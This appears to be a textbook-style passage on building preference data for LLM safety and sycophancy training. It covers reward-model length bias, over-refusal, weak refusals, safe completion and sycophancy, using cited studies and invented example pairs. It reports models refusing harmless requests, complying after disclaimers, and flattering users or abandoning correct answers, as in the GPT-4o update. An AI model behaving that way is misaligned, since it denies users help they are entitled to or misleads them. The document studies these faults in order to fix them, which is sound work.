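Efforts to remove a preference for long answers have also affected the reward models that developers use to label pairs. Fein and colleagues tested five of these models on maths problems. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct solution in two versions, one concise and one verbose. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

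All five showed a significant bias. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing concise correct solutions over wrong answers, but usually chose the verbose correct ones. Several newer models, trained on data that their developers had curated to avoid rewarding length, had the opposite bias and more often preferred a shorter wrong answer when the correct solution was verbose. A correct solution can reasonably be marked down for padding, but it should still rank above a wrong one. Preference pairs that rank it lower would teach a model to value brevity over correctness.

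Fein and colleagues corrected the length bias without retraining the reward models. They used each model's activations on verbose and concise solutions to find a direction representing length, then removed it before the model calculated its score. This reduced both the older model's preference for length and the newer models' penalty. They also tested the reward models on picking the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. The correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended requests, they had to find the direction using open-ended examples, so a developer should test a reward model for both faults on the type of prompt it will label.

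## Weak refusals and refusals of harmless requests

After safety training, a model may still help with requests it should decline, or it may decline harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Because the same model can do both, a developer sorts the evaluation outputs by what the model should have done and what it did. The invented counts below cover 100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones that resemble them.

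| | Model declined | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| It should have declined | 88 (refusal) | 12 (harmful compliance) |
| It should have answered | 60 (over-refusal) | 240 (helpful answer) |

This model refuses 88% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate of 37% doesn't help with diagnosis, because a model that refused 25 harmful requests and 123 harmless ones would have the same rate.

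*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) measured how often five models refused harmful and harmless requests, using 12,077 Arabic prompts. Llama 3 8B refused 79.6% of harmful prompts and 10.6% of harmless ones. Fanar, a model built for Arabic, did worse on both, at 74.7% and 28.8%. ALLaM, another Arabic model, refused 86.2% of harmful prompts and 19.4% of harmless ones, so whether it is better than Llama depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

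Some requests fit neither row of the table. For example, a model asked how burglars get into houses should describe common weak points and how to secure them, but it should not explain how to open a particular lock. These mixed requests need their own code because a full answer and a refusal would both be mistakes.

### Four kinds of weak refusal

Harmful compliance and poor refusals take several forms, and each needs different pairs.

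| Fault | What the response does | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Gives the harmful help | Does the response contain help it should withhold? |
| Disclaimer, then compliance | Warns that the request is dangerous, then fulfils it | Does harmful help follow the warning? |
| Refusal that gives way | Declines one wording and fulfils another | Are the responses to all the wordings safe? |
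| Refusal that offers no help | Declines in a sentence and stops | Does the response give a reason or a safe alternative? |

Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can count a response as a refusal when it opens with a disclaimer and then complies. Treating every non-refusal as harmful is the opposite mistake. In an audit by Zbib and colleagues, people found 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the requested help, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

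A developer has to test the same request in several forms to find refusals that fail under some of them. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. An average over all prompts can hide inconsistency within the sets. If 90% of a model's responses to the three versions are safe, all three responses could be safe in anywhere from 70% to 90% of the sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often.

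A bare refusal is safe but doesn't help the user. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training work that replaces such refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### Pairs for each kind of request

The invented pairs below are about email accounts and passwords. Descriptions in brackets stand for longer responses.

| Request | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: How do I get into my ex-wife's email account? | I can't help you get into her account. If you need the messages for a court case, a lawyer can tell you how to request them. | [Instructions for getting in] |
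| Mixed: How do scammers get people to hand over their passwords? | [Common warning signs and what to do about each] | [A scam message that is ready to send] |
| Mixed: the same question | [The same answer] | I can't help with that. |
| Harmless: How do I get into my own email account if I've forgotten the password? | Choose "Forgot password" on the sign-in page and follow the steps to confirm that the account is yours. | I can't help with getting into email accounts. |

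A request with both harmless and harmful parts needs two preference pairs. One pair ranks a partial answer above a full answer, which discourages dangerous detail. The other ranks the partial answer above a refusal, which discourages excessive caution.

Each kind of weak refusal needs slightly different preference pairs. When a model adds a disclaimer and then complies, the chosen response can keep the warning and drop the harmful help, so that the warning doesn't predict the label. When a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version, the prompts should include the wordings that got an answer. For bare refusals, the chosen response adds a reason and an alternative, which also makes it longer. To keep length from predicting the label, other pairs should have a short, useful refusal as the chosen response and a long lecture as the rejected one.

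The developer also has to decide whether people or the model should write the refusals. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with ones its SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to decline, and adopts the model's. The rejected responses also come from that model, so both responses in each preference pair have the same source.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a generator that writes matched prompts on the same topic, one asking for facts, history or explanation and the other for something harmful, such as targeted manipulation. An early version of its data used the model's answers to the harmless prompts unchecked, while a later version kept only answers that passed a check for refusals. This check matters when the data is meant to correct over-refusal, because the model may refuse a harmless prompt, and training on that refusal would reinforce the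 problem.

### Why refusals need matching answers

If the refusal is preferred to the answer in every pair, the rule "always refuse" predicts every label, just as "always abstain" does when a set contains only abstention pairs. A model can learn this rule quickly. When Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned their five models on refusals alone, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

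In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested each half of a balanced set separately. For each test, they used 2,400 examples to train a Llama 3.1 8B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training.

| Training examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 97.9% | 43.5% |
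| Harmless look-alikes only | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Half of each | 95.6% | 72.3% |

These were ordinary SFT examples, but the same shortcut is available to a model that learns from pairs.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, March 2026) offers an explanation of how refusals spread to harmless requests. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse the whole request can also teach it to associate these parts with refusal. The paper calls such harmless cues refusal triggers.

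To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A Llama 3 model without safeguards refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. When the training also included general harmless examples with four times the weight of the refusals, the model still refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% of rewritten requests that had much less in common with the originals. Refusal therefore depended partly on how closely a harmless request resembled the harmful ones in training.

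The remedy was to train on the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless look-alikes refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 10% | 0% | 84.6% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 96% | 95.8% | 0% |
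| 248 matched examples | 56% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Matching the prompts evidently mattered far more than their number. But the model still refused over half of one set of harmless look-alikes, and it refused slightly fewer harmful requests. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, so the last column can include harmless responses.

Another account, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), traces over-refusal to pretraining, where a model learns similar representations of harmful requests and requests that only look harmful. The two explanations are compatible, because pretraining could produce the similar representations and refusal training could then extend refusals from the harmful requests to the harmless ones.

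Xue and colleagues used SFT and reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well training on matched preference pairs works. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) provides some evidence about pairs. Llama 3.1 8B got better results from DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs than from DPO on the larger preference set.

### Symbolic Preference Labeling

Whether a refusal is the chosen or the rejected response depends on how the labeller reads the request. An LLM judge gives a verdict without a reliable record of that reading, so its mistakes are hard to trace. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) separates the reading from the verdict. In its method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, a language model only records its reading in a form, and fixed rules produce the verdict.

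1. Llama 3.3 70B reads the prompt and records its topic, choosing from ten categories. It also answers five yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt has an explicit study or research purpose, a historical setting or a fictional one, and whether it asks for a specific method or for ordered steps.
2. For each response, the model records whether it refuses, gives substantive information, adds caveats, or points to sources of help.
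3. Eight rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, they are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.
4. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the program discards the pair.

Six of the rules fit in a table.

| Prompt | Verdict on a refusal | Verdict on a substantive answer |
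|---|---|---|
| Everyday topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic with a study, historical or fictional framing, and no request for a method or steps | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic with a request for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |

Another rule classifies a response as partial compliance if it neither refuses nor says anything useful. The last rule treats a refusal about self-harm as justified if it points to sources of help, unless the prompt belongs in the middle row of the table. Lyu and Rahmani used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts.

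The invented prompt "For a class on online safety, why do phishing emails work?" is about deception, has a study purpose, and doesn't ask for a method. An explanation is helpful compliance and a refusal is unjustified, so the explanation is chosen. If the language model wrongly records a request for a method, the refusal becomes justified, the explanation becomes harmful compliance, and the label reverses. Because the attributes are stored, a reviewer can find the error, correct one entry, and recompute the label without running the model again.

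Lyu and Rahmani found errors of this sort when they compared the recorded prompt attributes with the votes of six people on 200 prompts. The model marked 43 prompts as asking for steps when the people had voted that they didn't, and it never made the opposite mistake. It refused to fill in the form for eight prompts, all harmful requests about self-harm. Nobody checked the response attributes this way.

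The rules also leave two gaps. First, they don't cover answers to or refusals of a plain question on a sensitive topic, such as "Is it a crime to read someone else's email?", because it has no special framing and doesn't ask for a method. Models may refuse harmless questions like this. Second, when a request on a sensitive topic does ask for a method, the rules count any substantive answer as harmful compliance, even a safe partial one. The approach therefore can't produce the pairs that many mixed requests need.

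### What a small shift shows

The labelled set contained 465 pairs. A helpful answer was preferred to an unjustified refusal in 373 pairs, a justified refusal to harmful compliance in 90, and a partial answer to an unjustified refusal in 2. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B on these pairs with DPO, using five random seeds. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 655 toxic prompts, all from the OR-Bench benchmark. The control in the table used the same pairs, but with labels from an earlier procedure that assessed the prompt separately for each response.

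| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| After training, Symbolic Preference Labeling | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| After training, control labels | 43.81% | 84.74% |

The trained model refused about 58 fewer harmless prompts and 7 fewer toxic ones. Refusing was the wrong response in 375 of the 465 pairs (81%), so the model could match most of the labels by simply refusing less, and some of the change is probably a general drop in refusals. But the odds of refusing fell by about 16% on harmless prompts and 9% on toxic ones, which suggests that the model also learned a little about when to refuse.

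The comparison with the control is stronger evidence that the labels mattered. The two sets contained the same responses and differed only in which response was preferred in 65 pairs, yet the refusal rates on harmless prompts differed by 3 percentage points. On the 443 pairs that an LLM judge could also rank, training on the judge's labels left the refusal rate almost unchanged at 45.58%, while training on the rule-based labels lowered it to 40.47%. This isn't a fair comparison of the two labellers, because the rules were used to select the pairs.

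The result was consistent across seeds, with a 95% interval of 3.98 to 4.75 points for the drop in refusals of harmless prompts. That interval doesn't account for the choice of pairs, test prompts or model. The refusal detector only looked for set phrases in the first 400 characters of each response. Someone would have to read the 7 extra responses to toxic prompts to learn whether they are dangerous answers or safe alternatives, and the 58 extra responses to harmless prompts to learn whether they are useful. Even a small drop in refusals of toxic prompts is worth checking, because pairs that favoured compliance weakened safeguards in models trained on Dolci.

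Much larger shifts are possible when the fault is new. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model that refused 40.5% of harmless prompts in Hausa after SFT on hand-checked data. DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. But 11.0% was close to the rate before SFT, so DPO had mostly undone the damage from SFT. Gemma's refusals come from its developer's much longer post-training, and a few hundred pairs may be too few to change them much.

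DPO in the Hausa experiment had less effect on the quality of refusals. Its training signal concerns whether a response refuses and does little to teach the model to refuse in fluent Hausa, so that fluency had to come from SFT.

### Choosing the proportion

In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues trained the same model on many combinations of examples to find the best mix. They first used only harmful requests, and safety barely improved beyond about 1,000 examples. They then combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 harmful requests with 600 to 1,400 harmless look-alikes. The table gives the results for 1,200 harmful requests, on a validation set of 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

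| Harmless look-alikes added | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

They settled on 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 look-alikes. The grid is good evidence for adding look-alikes, since the first 600 removed two-thirds of the over-refusals, but it is weak evidence for an exact ratio. The difference between 1.4% and 1.8% is two prompts out of 500, and a mix of 1,000 harmful requests and 1,400 look-alikes did about as well, with 1.5% unsafe responses and 1.0% over-refusals. The validation prompts also closely resembled the training data. On XSTest, which came from elsewhere, the finished model refused 34.8% of harmless prompts.

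The choice of prompts probably explains much of the set's success. For the harmful half, Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features more common in harmful requests than in ordinary ones. They then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word. In a separate test with 1,200 examples, 10.0% of responses to one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) were unsafe with this selection method, compared with 19.7% with random selection.

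For the harmless half, one model rewrote each prompt until a safety filter flagged it but a second model still judged it harmless. The resulting 2,400 examples gave a better overall balance between safety and over-refusal than the 262,000 in WildJailbreak, an existing dataset. With Llama, the advantage was almost entirely in safety, since both sets led to nearly the same average over-refusal rate.

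When Zbib and colleagues mixed refusals with general helpful examples, the best mixture contained 95% helpful examples for four of their models and 80% for Fanar, so an equal split isn't always best. The mixtures may have required so many helpful examples because general examples do less than look-alikes to offset each refusal.

Those experiments also used ordinary SFT examples. Zbib and colleagues then trained the resulting models with DPO on preference pairs, 10,000 with harmful prompts and 10,000 with harmless ones. For harmful prompts, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was harmful, while for harmless prompts, the preferred response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal.

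| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO | Harmless prompts refused, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

The same balanced pairs made three models refuse less and one refuse more, and none of the four improved on both measures. The harmless prompts came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the models may have learned to tell the collections apart without learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the study didn't test this. A developer can start with equal numbers of closely matched pairs, but has to measure both refusal rates and adjust the mix for each model.

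### Balanced DPO

Balanced DPO balances the influence of the chosen and rejected responses within each preference pair. It doesn't adjust the proportion of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained on real preference pairs, 10,000 with safe requests and 10,000 with unsafe ones.

They suspected that a model overfits to whichever response it finds easier to connect with the request. To measure this, they estimated the mutual information I between request and response, which is how much seeing the request reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token. The loss, apart from a factor that keeps the overall gradient at its usual size, is

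loss = −log σ( w⁺ · r⁺ − w⁻ · r⁻ )

w⁺ = 2(I⁻)ᵃ / [ (I⁺)ᵃ + (I⁻)ᵃ ]

w⁻ = 2(I⁺)ᵃ / [ (I⁺)ᵃ + (I⁻)ᵃ ]

As before, r⁺ and r⁻ are β times the change in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The exponent a was 1.5 in the main experiments. If the mutual information I is 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the chosen response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one 1.48, so training works mainly by making the rejected response less likely. This would be the typical case on unsafe requests, where the models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe response.

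For Qwen 2 7B, the share of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 80.5% to 84.0% with ordinary DPO and to 92.0% with Balanced DPO. The weights alone gave 85.3% and the gradient correction alone 86.6%, so most of the gain over ordinary DPO required both. Balanced DPO also beat ordinary DPO on this test for the other two models Zhao and colleagues trained.

These results don't show whether the models became better at deciding when to refuse. XSTest contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Their pairs for safe requests also kept the dataset's original preferences, which don't necessarily compare an answer with a refusal. Anyone who uses the method for repair should first test it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

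### From refusal to safe completion

In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained models to handle dangerous requests, starting with GPT-5. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with a question about igniting a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration or building explosives, so a full answer could be dangerous, but a refusal would fail an honest user.

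Refusals that depend on guessing the user's intent are also easy to get around. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. The model refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and fully answered the other.

Safe completion judges the response instead of the user. The model first learns through SFT to choose among a direct answer, a safe and general answer, and a refusal that includes a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplies the two scores. The scores below are invented examples for responses to a mixed request.

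| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safe overview with useful alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A refusal that offers a useful alternative still helps the user, so it can also earn a high reward. In line with this, OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to judge responses by whether they would make harm materially easier. The model should still decline when a user states a clear intent to cause harm.

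Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion. Human reviewers rated 87% of the refusal-trained model's responses safe, compared with 90% of the safe-completion model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a larger advantage over o3, but those models differed in much more than safety training. GPT-5's unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

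Safe completion did slightly worse than refusal training in one category of the controlled comparison, malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity. Safe completions were also still rare for requests that include images. *DUAL-Bench* found in October 2025 that the GPT-5 family gave them in only 7.9% of cases on average, the highest rate of any model family it tested.

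A general answer isn't necessarily safe. Uppaal and colleagues sorted 20 models' responses to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe because they could still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Responses that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were much less likely to be unsafe. Small changes in wording could also move a model from a safe response to an unsafe one. The rankings of individual models should be read with some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses, and both were among the models tested.

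OpenAI used reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, but these findings bear on how to write the chosen response for a mixed request. For the question about scammers, an answer that teaches the user to recognise a scam message is safer and more useful than a vaguer description of how to deceive people. The pairs should also include several wordings of each request, so that the safe answer doesn't depend on one wording.

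## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or good advice. Blank and colleagues distinguish sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user. Models trained on Dolci gave such praise when people shared nonsensical ideas about physics. Earlier work they cite found that the two forms correspond to independent directions in a model's activations, so preference pairs that correct one may not correct the other.

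### The two-turn test

In the usual test for sycophantic agreement, which Blank and colleagues also used, the user objects to the model's first answer without giving a reason, and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model replaces with wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, and 48 of those answers become wrong after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model has abandoned 32% of its correct answers (48/150). Some answers might have changed anyway, so the developer repeats the test with a neutral second message, such as a request for the final answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) included a message of this kind. If 6 of the 150 answers change after the neutral message, the objection accounts for about 28 of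 the 32 percentage points.

The 50 questions with wrong first answers don't count towards sycophancy. *SPINE* (2026), a test with longer conversations, records them separately as ignorance. The developer can use them to separately measure how often the model accepts the right answer when the user supplies evidence for it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) warns that a single rate of changed answers mixes these corrections with capitulations.

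How often a model gives up a correct answer depends heavily on how the user objects. After SFT, Olmo 3 7B gave up 12.5% of its correct answers when the user only objected, but 97.5% when the user also named a specific wrong answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* compared eleven frontier models and found that their ranking under a bare challenge was almost unrelated to their ranking under an opposing opinion. Developers should therefore report results for the two kinds of objection separately. A two-turn test can also miss failures. In *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight frontier models in longer conversations, 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

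A model can have a low rate without giving the user's opinion less weight. Yao and colleagues measured a model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user suggests. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 4 will overturn a lead of 3 but not a lead of 6. In the models they tested, post-training made the typical lead over the second-best answer about two to twenty times as large. A model can thus become harder to sway because it is more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, and only the second count will show this.

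### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

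Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because a sycophantic model pleases its users too much.

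Developers can check a reward model for the same bias before training with it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured whether a reward model gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user's bias. On prompts where it did, choosing the highest-scoring of several samples made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of samples. On prompts where the reward model scored disagreement higher, this selection made sycophancy less common.

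### Pairs for holding and changing an answer

Preference pairs meant to reduce sycophantic agreement start from a conversation in which the user has already objected. The examples below are invented, and bracketed descriptions stand for longer responses.

| Situation | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model correctly gave Na as the symbol for sodium, and the user doubts it. | It is Na. The letters come from natrium, the Latin name. | You're right, sorry. The symbol is So. |
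| The model wrongly gave P as the symbol for potassium, and the user's textbook lists P as phosphorus. | You're right, sorry. The symbol is K. | It is P. The letter comes from the English name. |
| The user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. | [A friendly account of the risks] | [Praise for the user's courage] |
| The user shares a correct proof and asks for an opinion. | [Confirmation that the proof works] | [Criticism of a flaw that isn't there] |

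The second and fourth rows are balancing pairs, which keep the model from learning never to back down or to criticise everything.

The first two rows also differ in an unintended way, since only the user who is right offers evidence. If that were true of the whole set, the model could learn to follow anyone who mentions a textbook. The set should therefore include some users who are wrong but cite a source and others who are right but don't cite one.

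*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a simple balanced dataset. For each trivia question, the user proposes a wrong answer in one prompt and the right answer in another, and asks in both whether it is correct. The chosen response corrects the wrong answer and confirms the right one. The study trained two models on 1,000 such pairs each. It also trained control versions on the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels, so the effect of the labels can be separated from that of DPO training in general.

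### Results of training on these pairs

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had found that a model trained only to resist persuasion lost its ability to accept right answers. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured the same effect with DPO. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and safety. A simulated user then argued with the model for three turns, defending a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong.

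GPT-4o mini wrote ideal replies that rebutted the misleading arguments and accepted the valid ones. Each training pair used an ideal reply as the chosen response and the original reply from the model being trained as the rejected one. Further pairs favoured the correct option after each ideal reply. One training set covered only resisting misleading arguments, while the other also covered accepting valid ones. In the table, "lost" is the share of initially right answers that the model had abandoned after three turns, and "corrected" is the share of initially wrong answers that it had changed to right ones.

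| Training | Knowledge: lost | Knowledge: corrected | Safety: lost | Safety: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| None, with a prompt urging caution | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resistance only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Resistance and acceptance | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The model trained only to resist had nearly stopped changing its answers. Training on the balanced set worked well for safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its correct answers. One possible reason, which Tan and colleagues did not test, is that the model lacked the knowledge needed to tell good arguments from bad ones. Before training, its initial answers were correct on 72% of the safety questions but only 37% of the knowledge questions.

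In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) made the two cases easier to tell apart by having users either push back without a reason or supply a reference note that supported the right answer. They built preference pairs from each model's own behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B had 336 pairs for resisting pressure and 875 for accepting evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points after DPO. Yielding is the share of right answers lost under pressure, and updating is the share of wrong answers corrected by the note.

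| Questions | Yielding, resistance pairs only | Updating, resistance pairs only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Using both kinds of pair prevented the large losses in updating but made the model yield more often on maths. Across four models and four question sets, the combined pairs reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in 10 of 16 cases. Qwen 3 8B benefited least. Before training, it yielded 17% of the time on average, compared with 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the resistance pairs alone made it yield more on all four sets. Developers should therefore check that a model yields too often before training it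 to resist.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours are hard to separate because they depend on many of the same parts of the model. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour, 38% to 90% were shared, depending on the model and questions. The notes in their experiment always supported the right answer, so the results don't show whether the trained models would resist false evidence.

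System prompts can also produce the opposite fault, in which a model withholds support that the user deserves. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made this fault more likely. Grok 4.6, which had the lowest sycophancy rate, already failed 26.4% of the scenarios that tested for it.

Preference pairs have had mixed results against a broader form of sycophancy, in which a model endorses whatever the user has done. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a DPO baseline for Qwen 3 8B, with preferences inferred from human responses to the same prompts. The training metrics were good, but on open-ended questions the model still didn't endorse users' actions at the intended rate.

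### Sycophancy from pairs that don't show it

In a study published in August 2026, Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy during DPO, from 12% to 32%, to the delta-learning pairs, although none of them showed a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses in those pairs, and Qwen 3 0.6B, which is far less sycophantic, wrote the rejected ones.

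To test whether the difference between the two writers mattered, the researchers had nine models from three families answer the same prompts, then trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on different pairings. The log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. The table shows eight of these pairings, with ratios calculated from the published rates.

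| Chosen writer / rejected writer | Ratio of their rates | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B / Qwen 3 0.6B | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 22.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B / Olmo 2 32B | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B / Qwen 3 14B | 1.3 | 6.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B / Qwen 3 4B | 0.8 | 24.5% |
| Olmo 2 32B / Olmo 2 7B | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B / Qwen 3 14B | 0.1 | 0.2% |

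The larger model in a pairing was usually more sycophantic, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sycophancy and size. Of the Olmo 2 models, however, the smaller is more sycophantic, and using it for the chosen responses gave the higher rate, as the ratio predicts. The pairings of Qwen 3 4B and 14B showed the opposite of what the ratio predicts, so the ratio is a good predictor but probably not the whole cause.

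Swapping the labels in the original delta-learning pairs cut the rate to 0.6%, but it isn't a usable fix because the model's accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56% to 39%. Accuracy fell partly because a fifth of the model's responses no longer contained a readable answer.

The form of the loss helps to explain these results. In delta-learning data, the label depends only on which model wrote the response. The reward that best explains such labels is

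r(x, y) = log[ p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers give to the response. Qwen 3 32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen 3 0.6B to 0.6%. If the same reward applies when a user objects, giving in earns log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, while holding firm earns log(86.4/99.4), or about −0.14. The reward favours giving in even though both writers usually hold firm. Swapping the labels reverses both signs.

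SFT on the chosen responses only teaches the model to imitate Qwen 3 32B, without comparing those responses with the rejected ones. Qwen 3 32B's rate of 13.6% is close to the 12.5% that Olmo 3 already had, so imitation should change little. Olmo 3's rate rose to 21%, a larger increase than expected from imitation but less than half the increase from DPO. Six other preference methods, including SimPO, all gave rates of 32% or more.

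The formula doesn't explain why training on ordinary requests changes how a model responds to objections. Blank and colleagues compare the effect to other cases where harmless-looking training data changed seemingly unrelated behaviour.

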